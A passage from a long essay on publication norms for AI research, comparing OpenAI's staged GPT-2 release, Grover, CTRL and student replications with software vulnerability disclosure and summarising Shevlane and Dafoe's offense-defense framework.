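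The reviews between stages supplied some of the evidence that the February post had lacked. For example, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The medium model scored 6.07, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI released the full model partly because the last increase was so small. Computer security has no real equivalent of this procedure, because someone who finds a flaw cannot publish a weaker version of it and watch what people do with it. OpenAI could release smaller models first, and by doing so it departed from vulnerability disclosure and used a method better suited to AI.

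OpenAI remained the judge of its own work, though. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings could still change its plans, but it did not say how serious either would have to be. It had tried to involve others. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing, but they did not agree. In October, Crootof was still asking who should weigh the risks, and suggested that different kinds of harm might need different bodies to assess them.

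OpenAI gradually supplied the missing plan. In May it described the stages of the release but gave no date for the last one. In August it expected to release the full model "in a few months", and it did so in November. By then the EFF's complaint that OpenAI had no plan to publish no longer applied.

The wait was long by the standards of computer security, almost three times Project Zero's 90 days. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who had published their own copy in August, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software embargoes often last only about a month. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had no patch to write and so no obvious way to decide how long to wait. But OpenAI also lacked the pressure that a deadline puts on a vendor, because it was both finder and vendor and could postpone the release whenever it liked.

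The GPT-2 release also relied on people who had not agreed to keep anything secret. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI admitted it was often unclear whom to contact in another organization about unreleased research. Several companies held back their larger models anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did so out of respect for OpenAI's view, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news.

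Leahy announced in June that he would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. A call with Clark did not quite persuade him. He gave up the plan after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but that AI researchers needed to get used to letting each other take their time. OpenAI probably could not have kept persuading people one at a time when a copy cost less than $50,000 to make.

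### No vendor and no patch

OpenAI could improve its release schedule and include more people in the process, but it could not supply the vendor or the patch that vulnerability disclosure relies on. The closest thing to a patch was a program that detects machine-written text. In November, OpenAI released one that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, but judged that this was not accurate enough to use alone.

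Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a website, and the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time about both people's posts and GPT-2's. It would correctly flag 9,500 posts, but it would also flag 49,500 that people had written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. At 99.9 percent, false alarms would fall to 990.

Publishing a detector also lets attackers keep adjusting their text until it passes. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its detector would help people evade it. Publishing a patch doesn't have this drawback, because computers that have installed a good patch stay safe from the flaw it fixes even if attackers study the patch.

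The underlying difference is that a vulnerability report describes a defect in a particular product, while model weights are a general tool. Once everyone has installed the patch, the report is useless to attackers, but the weights stay useful to them after any single defense. If email providers learned to block every phishing message that GPT-2 wrote, the same weights could still produce fake reviews. People can also adapt the weights. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for those ideologies.

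Once the weights were public, OpenAI had very little control over any of this. In the license, it asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to say clearly when they had used it to generate text. Shevlane doubted that the request was legally binding and knew of no attempt to enforce it.

A general tool also has many legitimate users, so keeping it secret does more harm than keeping a software flaw secret. Hardly anyone needs an unpatched flaw except attackers and the people trying to stop them. By the summer of 2019, programmers could use an autocomplete tool built on GPT-2, and the EFF's example of BERT suggests how much other research can come from an open model. Each month of delay held back programmers and researchers like these, a problem that a software embargo mostly avoids.

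On the other hand, mistakes are harder to correct. Crootof observed that a laboratory can publish later but can't take a publication back. This is also true of vulnerabilities, but a patch eventually makes the published details harmless. No patch does this for released model weights, so the argument for pausing before a release is stronger in AI than in computer security. It is much harder to say when to stop waiting. Crootof warned that if researchers gave too much importance to harms they could not predict, they might never publish, and the public would lose beneficial technology.

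GPT-2's weights eventually lost their value to attackers because they became easy to replace, not because anyone had fixed anything. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024, training a model of the same class cost about $20, and anyone could download much larger ones.

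## Computer-security arguments for publishing text generators in full

OpenAI's critics used the comparison with computer security at least as much as OpenAI did. In 2019, three other teams released text generators about as large as the full GPT-2, and all three defended their releases with ideas from security research. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these ideas were especially suited to arguing for prompt and full publication.

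The teams shared three arguments: attackers can build the tool anyway, defenders have to study an attack to stop it, and secrecy gives no lasting protection. These arguments often make sense for software flaws, but for a text generator each depends on further assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

### Grover, a fake-news generator for defenders

In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model that writes whole news articles, including the headline and the author's name, from whatever details the user supplies. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it can write the story in the style of a chosen newspaper. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2.

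Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, took their method from threat modeling, in which security specialists work out what an attacker could do before they design defenses. They built Grover, the kind of text generator a propagandist would want, and tested how convincing its articles were. Paid raters gave articles from real propaganda websites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness. When Grover rewrote the articles, the average rose to 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news were less convincing than real news articles.

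The team then adapted Grover to detect machine-written articles. The detector identified Grover's articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best existing detectors. The team concluded that releasing generators was "critical" to defense.

The release itself was more cautious. The team published the code and the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, had shared it with more than 30 research teams when he defended the policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), and the team opened it to everyone several months after the first release. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his own. He gave three reasons for sharing the model:

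- Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage, because a propagandist would still need a lot of human labor to keep its articles on message.
- The largest version cost only about $35,000 to build, including the data, so a serious adversary could train something bigger.
- Researchers working on defenses needed the weights.

He was unhappy with vetting applicants, which took a lot of time and followed rules his team had made up alone. He suggested that reviewers could examine a small version of a risky model and vote on whether its developers should release the rest.

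### Salesforce's CTRL

The software company Salesforce released CTRL in September 2019. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest language model anyone had published, and Salesforce made all the trained versions available at once. Users steer CTRL with labels called control codes. One code produces a product review with a chosen star rating, and a made-up web address can set the publication, subject and date of an article.

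Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and criticized OpenAI for withholding it on those grounds. When he released his own model, CTRL, he accepted that such models posed dangers but saw this as a reason for more openness. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he compared CTRL to "information security research", where people need access to a tool to guard against its misuse.

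As precautions, Salesforce had experts at the Partnership on AI review the plan and worked through misuse scenarios. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) also describe a code of conduct, which they admit has no legal force, and an email address where users could report how they were using the model. They likened this to monitoring a product after it goes on sale. The comparison overstates Salesforce's control, since it could not recall the weights as a manufacturer can recall a faulty product.

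CTRL could also estimate which part of its training data a passage most resembled, and Salesforce suggested using this to analyze large amounts of generated text. The method would have been a weak defense against disinformation. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top match from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warned that the method does not measure whether a statement is true.

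### Two student copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, the German undergraduate who tried to rebuild GPT-2, had no funding and had never used this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, on top of computing power that Google donated. He published his code and some smaller models, and provisionally planned to release the largest on 1 July.

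Leahy soon learned, with OpenAI's help, that his copy was poor. It scored 109.47 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while GPT-2 scored 8.63 (lower is better). In his *Addendum* (2019), he explained that he had made beginner's mistakes in his first evaluation, such as mixing training data with test data. He now doubted that his largest model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download.

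Leahy still kept his model private. He thought someone could use it as a shortcut and save much of the cost of training a better one. His main reason, however, was that he now believed AI developers should give each other time, and that a release would undermine that message however weak the model was. Crootof described his decision as an attempt to help establish norms for responsible release. This reason concerned later, more dangerous models, so it would hold even if GPT-2 was easy to copy, as he had good reason to believe.

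Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who also had no experience with language models, chose to release their copy of GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again donated, and reports results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI about technical details, without success.

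### Whether attackers can build the tool anyway

Attackers can usually get a copy of the same software that a researcher studied and search it for flaws themselves. If they miss the flaw the researcher found, another may serve them just as well. But the argument has limits even for software, because the 2017 studies of rediscovery suggested that most flaws had only one known finder within a year. An attacker would therefore often not have found the particular flaw that a researcher published.

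A text generator has to be trained, so the argument holds only if the people who would misuse one have the money and skill to train it, and would go to the trouble. The student projects showed that people outside the large laboratories could do it, which is important evidence against OpenAI's strategy. But these students knew how to program and paid for little of their computing power. Someone selling fake reviews would have to find $50,000 or persuade Google to donate the computing time. Persuading Google may have been easier than it sounds, as Leahy said it had not asked him for formal qualifications.

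The two copies also suggest that earlier publications made the work easier. Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but his model was much worse. Gokaslan and Cohen started from Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and got close to GPT-2's results. These are only two cases, and Leahy believed his mistakes were easy to fix. Still, every team that publishes a model because attackers could build it anyway makes building it a little easier.

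Zellers was mainly thinking of adversaries with far more money than a university, and withholding Grover would hardly have affected them. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that this leaves out the many attackers with less expertise and computing power, who are less likely to get the knowledge without the publication (Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession"). CTRL may have helped these attackers more than Grover's largest model did. Zellers had counted poor control over the output as one reason existing generators were not very dangerous, and Salesforce had designed CTRL to improve that control.

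If $50,000 is too little to stop attackers from training their own model, it is also too little to stop a defender like Facebook, which could train one to study without waiting for a release. University researchers would benefit much more from free weights. Publishing a model that is easy to copy therefore helps defense mainly when the important defenders have less money than the attackers. Academics facing a government may be in that position, but a large online platform facing spammers probably isn't.

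Training costs have since fallen a great deal. The best-known example is the $20 copy of GPT-2 described in *28th May 2024* on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). That copy was of the smallest version, which OpenAI had published on the first day, so its price is little guide to the cost of copying the version that OpenAI withheld.

In a newer version of the argument, attackers don't need to train a model. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller, cheaper open-source models can match the leading ones if they have a better harness, the software that controls a model's inputs and actions. An attacker would then only need to download a model and do some programming. This makes withholding a leading model less useful, at least for tasks where a better harness can compensate for a weaker model. But attackers have this option only because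 other developers chose to publish their models.

### Whether defenders have to study the attack

A vulnerability report shows a software maker which code to fix. It may also show an attacker what to exploit, but the maker can't write a patch without knowing where the flaw is. The same argument justifies publishing a text generator only if studying the generator leads to a working defense and somebody uses it. Defenders must also need the weights, because otherwise samples or limited access would be enough.

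Grover provided good evidence that studying a generator helps defenders. To keep its articles coherent, the team made Grover choose each word only from the most probable candidates, which together held, say, 96 percent of the probability. People sometimes choose a word from the remaining 4 percent. If each word in a human article has a 96 percent chance of being among the probable ones, the chance that the first 100 words all are is 0.96^100, or less than 2 percent. A long article without a single improbable word therefore looks suspicious. To notice this, a detector needs to judge which words are improbable much as the generator does, and the team thought this might be why Grover was so good at detecting its own articles.

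However, building a detector does not always require the attacker's exact model. Zellers reported that Grover could identify news articles by GPT-2 with 96 percent accuracy, even though it had not been trained on any. Once researchers had Grover, they had less need for the full GPT-2, at least for detecting fake news.

Defenders can also have the weights without everyone else having them. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without giving them the weights, but expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hinder research. His own policy of sending the weights to approved teams avoided much of the second problem. It was closer to coordinated disclosure, where the vendor gets the details first, than to full publication. His objections to this policy were practical and reasonable, since any vetting procedure will miss some useful people. But they apply to the process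 as a small university team had to run it, and a better-funded organization might have run it well.

It was less clear who would use the resulting defense. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as people upload them, much as YouTube scans videos for pornography. They wanted people to check the results, because a detector could flag real news. Some legitimate websites already published articles generated from templates, and a detector of machine writing cannot tell whether an article is true. Installing a software patch doesn't usually require this kind of judgment.

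Socher's version of the argument was weaker than Zellers's. The Grover team had tested a defense and made it available to other researchers, while Salesforce mostly hoped that CTRL would encourage work on detection. Zellers wanted norms that discouraged people from releasing attacks before there were defenses against them, a standard CTRL would have had trouble meeting.

### "Security through obscurity"

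Security specialists criticize systems as "security through obscurity" when they are safe only while nobody knows how they work. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a word or number, that the users can easily change.

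His reasons were practical. An enemy will eventually capture a code book or a machine, or bribe someone who knows how it works. An army can change its key in minutes, but replacing the whole system may take years. Modern cryptographers add that publishing a design lets outsiders find its weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design defenses. An army that follows it assumes that the enemy has a copy of its cipher machine, but has no reason to send the enemy one. Applied to GPT-2, the principle is useful to a shopping website, which should not rely on spammers lacking a good text generator. The site could accept reviews only from people who had bought the product, which would help whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The principle does not give OpenAI a reason to publish the weights, because GPT-2 was not protecting anything.

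The principle supports publication only if releasing a text generator exposes weaknesses that defenders can then remove. People who study published software often find flaws that its maintainers can fix. The weaknesses that GPT-2 could exploit were mostly in how people judge what they read and how websites accept text, and OpenAI's announcement had already drawn attention to them. Howard's separate argument, that publishing the weights would have made the warning more convincing, may be right.

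Computer security also distinguishes between describing an attack and supplying the means to carry it out. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws but not exploits. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019 when it published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the larger models. Releasing the weights is closer to publishing a working exploit. Some security researchers publish exploits and others don't, so the comparison doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have released the larger models. Its critics were drawing on the more permissive side of the field.

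They were right that secrecy would not last. OpenAI had acknowledged this from the start and hoped only to gain time, which is all an embargo on a software flaw provides. By comparing OpenAI's delay with a one-month software embargo, Gokaslan implied that some temporary secrecy can be reasonable, so he disagreed with OpenAI partly about how long it should last.

Kerckhoffs's principle is more of a problem for the detectors that were supposed to justify publication. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the Grover team found that if an attacker discards the articles the detector catches, the rest are harder to detect unless the detector can train on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. But a detector that works well only while attackers can't test their text against it relies on obscurity. Grover had this problem once its weights were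 public, because anyone who downloaded the generator could turn it into the detector.

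## What decides whether published research helps attackers or defenders

The teams that released Grover, CTRL and the Brown University copy of GPT-2 assumed that publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does with software flaws. In a 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe, both at Oxford University, tried to work out when this assumption holds. They list factors that people can apply to a whole field of research or to a single publication. They consider only whether publishing increases or reduces harm from deliberate misuse.

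### Earlier work on attack, defense and secrecy

Scholars of international relations use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and are more tempted to strike first. Later writers measured the balance as a ratio of spending. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length may much more than double the protection.

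Shevlane and Dafoe applied the term "offense-defense balance" to a piece of knowledge instead of a weapon or a type of war. Publishing a piece of knowledge can help one side more even when the other side has the overall advantage. Burglary may be easy in a town with bad locks, but a leaflet about those locks could still help residents more than burglars if the residents replace them.

Peter Swire, a law professor, asked in 2004 why computer security experts distrust secrecy when armies depend on it. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes his article, he sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

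| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain, such as facts that anyone can look up | Open source, such as program code that volunteers can check |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military, such as the position of a minefield | Information sharing, such as intelligence that agencies exchange |

Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers can be killed or injured discovering a hidden minefield, but a hacker can test a mass-market program repeatedly, with almost no risk or expense, and soon learn whatever its maker tried to hide. Armies can also warn their own side about a danger without telling the enemy, and can order units to act on the warning. A software company with millions of unknown customers usually can't do either, so it has more reason to publish.

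*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, argues that cryptographers who favor openness and military planners who favor secrecy are closer than they look. Cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle still keep the key secret, while someone sending a troopship across an ocean has no key to change and can only hide the route.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, looked at information that governments might withhold because of terrorism. In their simplest model, the government knows of one vulnerable target. The expected loss depends on the chance that terrorists know about the target, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it would do. Publishing makes terrorists more likely to know about the target, but if it also leads people to protect the target, an attack is less likely to succeed. The government should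 publish when the second effect changes the expected loss more than the first. With several targets the choice is harder, because protecting one may send the attackers to another.

They also modeled a race in which both sides search for weaknesses that neither has found yet. Publishing general data speeds up both searches, so the result depends on which side uses the data better. Shapiro and Siegel expected that to be the government, helped by universities and companies, because most terrorist groups do little research. That was a reasonable view of terrorists in 2010, but it may not apply to other attackers.

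In some of their cases, publication worked by putting pressure on defenders who already knew about the problem. After the September 2001 attacks, the American nuclear regulator revised the list of threats that power plants must withstand, but left out certain weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Public reports on weak security at the plants played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

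### What attackers gain from a publication

Publishing research adds little danger if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from each other. If they share readily, only one capable group needs to discover it for the rest to learn it.

As a rough test, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether an outsider could easily notice the weakness. Trains carried dangerous chemicals within blocks of the United States Capitol, and anybody could see them, so terrorists learned little from discussion of the danger. If the swabs that airports use to detect explosives missed a certain type of explosive, an outsider would need to do a lot of research to find out. Shapiro and Siegel think the government should keep information like that secret.

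Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the capacity to absorb and apply research. It depends on whether attackers read and understand the publication, and on how much money, equipment and other knowledge they still need. A chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly worked out how to make the nerve agent VX only after finding the formula for one of its precursors in a chemistry magazine. He had the training to use the formula, but few other readers of the magazine could have done anything dangerous with it.

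Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. For example, they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore count how easily knowledge transfers from one side to the other as part of this capacity.

### What defenders need in order to benefit

Shevlane and Dafoe list five factors for defenders. The first two are the same as for attackers, and the other three concern the solution. Shapiro and Siegel's article supplies examples for most of them:

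- Defenders gain little from a warning if they already knew about the danger. Alaska's main telephone exchange was in Seattle, and officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts told them. Where a technology has only one obvious misuse, another warning is redundant.
- Defenders have to be able to apply the research. Facebook's AI researchers could turn a paper on text generators into a filter, but the volunteers who run a small online forum probably could not.
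- Somebody has to work on a solution. By publishing basic data on the radiation that different materials give off, a government can interest academic physicists in detecting nuclear weapons in shipping containers, at little cost to itself.
- An effective solution has to exist. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data to show that terrorists could get past the fingerprint checks at the American border by making their prints harder to read. Checking more fingers when the prints were poor improved the system even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked.
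- The solution has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can fix its code once for all visitors. Protecting the electricity grid against the loss of large custom-made transformers meant that power companies had to buy spares, and they became serious about this only after many articles had drawn attention to the problem.

The decision whether to publish matters more when more harm is at stake. Publishing a flaw in Facebook can cause or prevent much more harm than publishing the same flaw in a small website.

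Researchers can also choose something between full publication and secrecy, such as putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the available options. One is sharing with selected defenders, which works best when the publisher knows who those defenders are. Shapiro and Siegel thought a government could often do this for a weakness at a known site, but not for general data, because it could not predict which outsider would find something useful. For example, the managers of the fingerprint system had never thought of the trick that Wein and Baveja found, so they had no reason to send anyone the data.

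### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of actors who gain from a publication depends on what it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone who can use it gains from its publication, including very capable states and companies. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. At the other extreme is a finished exploit that a beginner can run by pressing a button. They call this the script kiddie case, after the slang for attackers who use other people's programs without understanding them.

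A single AI project can produce several things with different zones:

- A new idea matters most to strong research groups that had not quite thought of it. They can do the rest of the work themselves.
- Code matters more to people with less skill. An expert can usually rebuild the program from a good paper, so publishing the code saves the expert some time but may be the only way a beginner gets it.
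- Trained weights matter most to people who can't afford the training. The more computing power a model takes to train, the more people this includes.

Publishing GPT-2's weights made little difference to a government with its own AI researchers, which could train a similar model itself, but it could help a spammer or a university researcher who could not afford the training.

Withholding code or weights does not permanently limit who can use a published idea. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper often leads other people to write the missing tools, which then let less skilled attackers use the idea too.

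### Software flaws, master keys, pathogens and nuclear engineering

Most of the factors that help defenders apply to software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers are fairly likely to find flaws on their own, since this is easier than making a scientific discovery. However, the 2017 studies of rediscovery cast doubt on whether attackers would find any particular flaw.

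Locks are harder to fix than software because somebody has to change them one at a time, rather than download a patch. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, described a way to make the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key and the lock it opens. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Schwartz (2003) reported that a security consultant had given the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who succeeded. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) warned building owners that there was no simple or complete countermeasure except to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case as an example of a solution that is expensive to spread.

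The case supports secrecy less clearly than that suggests. Blaze first shared the details privately with locksmiths, the police and security specialists, and went public after they had begun to leak. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, a reply to angry locksmiths, Blaze (2003) wrote that many of them called the method too dangerous to publish but also said that everyone already knew it. An instructor at the lock maker Schlage told Schwartz that he taught it in his classes and that it had been "true for 150 years". Students and burglars had also found versions of it, but customers did not know about it.

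So attackers were likely to have the knowledge without publication and defenders were not, which favors publication even when the fix is expensive. Better locks already existed, but according to Blaze they had failed in the market because customers never learned why they needed them. Publication could do little for existing buildings in the short term. Over the following decades it could influence which locks people bought, although Schlage's instructor doubted that many would pay for better ones. Builders often refused precautions that added only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a door.

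Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the quarrel partly to different habits in the two professions. Computer security researchers expect users to hear about a weakness and decide for themselves. In *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* (2003), Len Sassaman, a computer security specialist who joined an online argument about the paper, wrote that people in physical security mostly believed users were not the best judges of the threats they faced.

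Publishing research on pathogens can help either attackers or defenders. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and detailed instructions for making a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against would do little to help defenders. If scientists can develop a treatment quickly, publication may be worth the risk. Shapiro and Siegel, for instance, argued for sharing the genetic sequences of pathogens because drug companies could use them to develop vaccines sooner, and governments could then spend less on stockpiling medicines.

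Nuclear engineering is the clearest case for secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine somebody publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better able to defend their own. The design of a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Defenders benefit from knowing the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, but they can learn this without the bomb's design. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that a country with its own bomb may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

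### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 computers have the same flaw and a few attackers already know about it. They carry out 20 break-ins a week, or 1,040 in a year. If a researcher publishes the flaw together with a patch, many more attackers learn about it, and break-ins rise to 100 in the first week. After that, the weekly number falls as owners install the patch, staying proportional to the number of computers still unpatched.

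| What happens | Break-ins in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes or fixes the flaw | 1,040 |
| Publication, and each week owners patch half of the remaining computers | About 200 |
| Publication, and each week owners patch 1 percent of the remaining computers | About 4,070 |

In the fast case, the weekly numbers are 100, 50, 25 and so on, which add up to about 200. In the slow case, they are 100, 99, 98 and so on, and about 59 percent of the computers are still unpatched at the end of the year. The publication and the attackers are the same in both cases. Publishing reduces break-ins over the year if owners patch at least about 10 percent of the remaining computers each week.

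The result also depends on what attackers already knew. If they hadn't known about the flaw and would never have found it, there would have been no break-ins without publication, whereas publication would have led to 200 even with the fast patch. The example is slightly too favorable to publication because it assumes that nobody would have fixed the flaw without it.

Data on real attacks suggest that disclosing software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure of flaws with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets. But in a summary for the London School of Economics, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, since attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.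 They think this is because defenders acted faster. If so, the two effects roughly canceled out, at least for software, where fixes are comparatively easy to distribute.

### Why AI research may help attackers more often

Shevlane and Dafoe give three reasons for expecting publication to help defenders less in AI than in computer security.

One reason AI misuse can be harder to fix than a software flaw is that it often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Critics of secrecy had suggested warning the public about machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion is a burden and may also make people distrust true information. Telling users to decide for themselves also doesn't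 help them much if they have no good options.

Some social weaknesses have workable fixes. A company could require its staff to call an executive back on a known number before sending money, which would stop someone impersonating the executive, however good the imitation. But each company has to adopt the rule and get busy employees to follow it, which is much slower than an automatic software update. Shevlane and Dafoe expect solutions to exist in many cases and claim only that they will be harder, on average, to put in place than software fixes.

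Their second reason concerns programs that detect AI output. An attacker can train a model to evade a detector, as the Grover team's results suggested. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch the fake executive, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, pay for a great deal of computing, and deal with false alarms about ordinary conversations. The company may therefore decide not to install the detector.

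The remaining reason is that the most important defenders may not need the publication. When the misuse takes place on a large platform, the platform's owner often has more AI researchers and computing power than most attackers. It is therefore more likely to make the discovery independently, and publication mainly informs the weaker attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that many groups outside AI research could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few could have come up with the idea themselves, so a paper can matter even if its code is easy to reproduce.

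This argument is weaker when misuse affects many small organizations. A local newspaper that receives fake letters, for example, has no research department. Such organizations could benefit from published research, provided someone turns it into a tool they can use.

Shevlane and Dafoe, who call their analysis preliminary, "tentatively argue" that publication makes security worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They did not count cases or measure any of the factors. The comparison with computer security is the safer claim, but disclosure in software also helps defenders less than it did in 2020, because AI now turns patches into exploits much faster than people install them.

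The first reason also applies less to some AI research than to other work. A model that finds software flaws, for instance, exposes weaknesses that programmers can patch. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that AI is too broad for a single verdict. They recommend judging each line of research separately, but not each paper, because later work may remove the limitation that made an earlier result harmless. For example, critics of OpenAI had pointed out that GPT-2's output was hard to steer, a weakness that Grover and CTRL soon reduced.

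### Factors without weights

The framework is a checklist, and Shevlane and Dafoe do not say how much each factor should count. Two people could agree that a model is easy to copy, that detectors catch most of its output and that few websites will install the detectors, and still disagree about whether to publish the model. Swire's model has the same limitation. It rates its variables as high or low and gives no numbers, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical". Shapiro and Siegel did work out thresholds for releasing information, but they admit that some of the relevant quantities are unknowable, and the thresholds depend on estimates of what terrorists already know.

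A checklist can still help people identify what they disagree about. In the invented example, two experts who disagreed about publishing the flaw could try to find out whether owners patch more or less than 10 percent of the remaining computers a week, which is much easier to answer than whether openness is good for security. Nobody had comparable figures for how quickly readers or websites would adapt to text generators.

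The balance may also change as more people use the published knowledge. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled attacks that use undiscovered software flaws and found that more effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers benefit at first because defenders have left many flaws unfound, but with enough effort defenders find most of the flaws themselves. This suggests that publishing a tool for finding flaws could do harm in its first months and good in later years, a change that someone judging it only at release would miss.

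### Benefits and accidents outside the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out every benefit of publication except security. The others they mention are economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation among scientists and better public oversight of laboratories. Publishing may therefore be worthwhile even if it makes misuse somewhat worse. They describe their framework as one input to the decision, and their conclusion is not advice to withhold most AI research.

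The paper also focuses on people who intend harm, although an appendix briefly considers accidents. If a text generator produces unintended racist abuse, the defect is in the model, and its developers can delay publication until they have fixed it. Such a case is much more like ordinary vulnerability disclosure than misuse of a well-functioning model is.

### Whether researchers should ignore what others will publish

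Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five laboratories can build the same dangerous model, and all would prefer that nobody released it. If each expects the others to publish, it may conclude that its own restraint is pointless and publish too. If all five reason this way, their expectations come true and the model is released, which none of them wanted. They could avoid this if each chose as if it were deciding for all five. Leahy and AI21 Labs both held back their models, so such restraint is possible even without a formal agreement.

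It takes only one laboratory to make a model public. If four of five laboratories hold back and the fifth publishes, attackers get the model anyway, while the four have withheld useful work from defenders and everyone else. The four may also have lost the chance to release the model more carefully, for example with a detector for its output. A laboratory that knows another will publish next month should therefore take that into account when deciding whether to hold back.

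Shevlane and Dafoe extend the rule to the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. This is harder to defend, because a field can change what it publishes in future but can't withdraw earlier work. Ignoring existing work also makes it impossible to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Still, small contributions add up, as when Grover's code helped Gokaslan and Cohen copy GPT-2.

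The rule therefore suits some decisions better than others. Conferences and funding bodies set policy for many researchers at once, and others are likely to imitate a prominent laboratory, so these institutions should consider the whole field. For a researcher with little influence, a realistic forecast of what others will do seems at least as important, although people who want to publish have a motive to assume that others will publish the same work sooner than they really will.

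### Harm from faster AI progress

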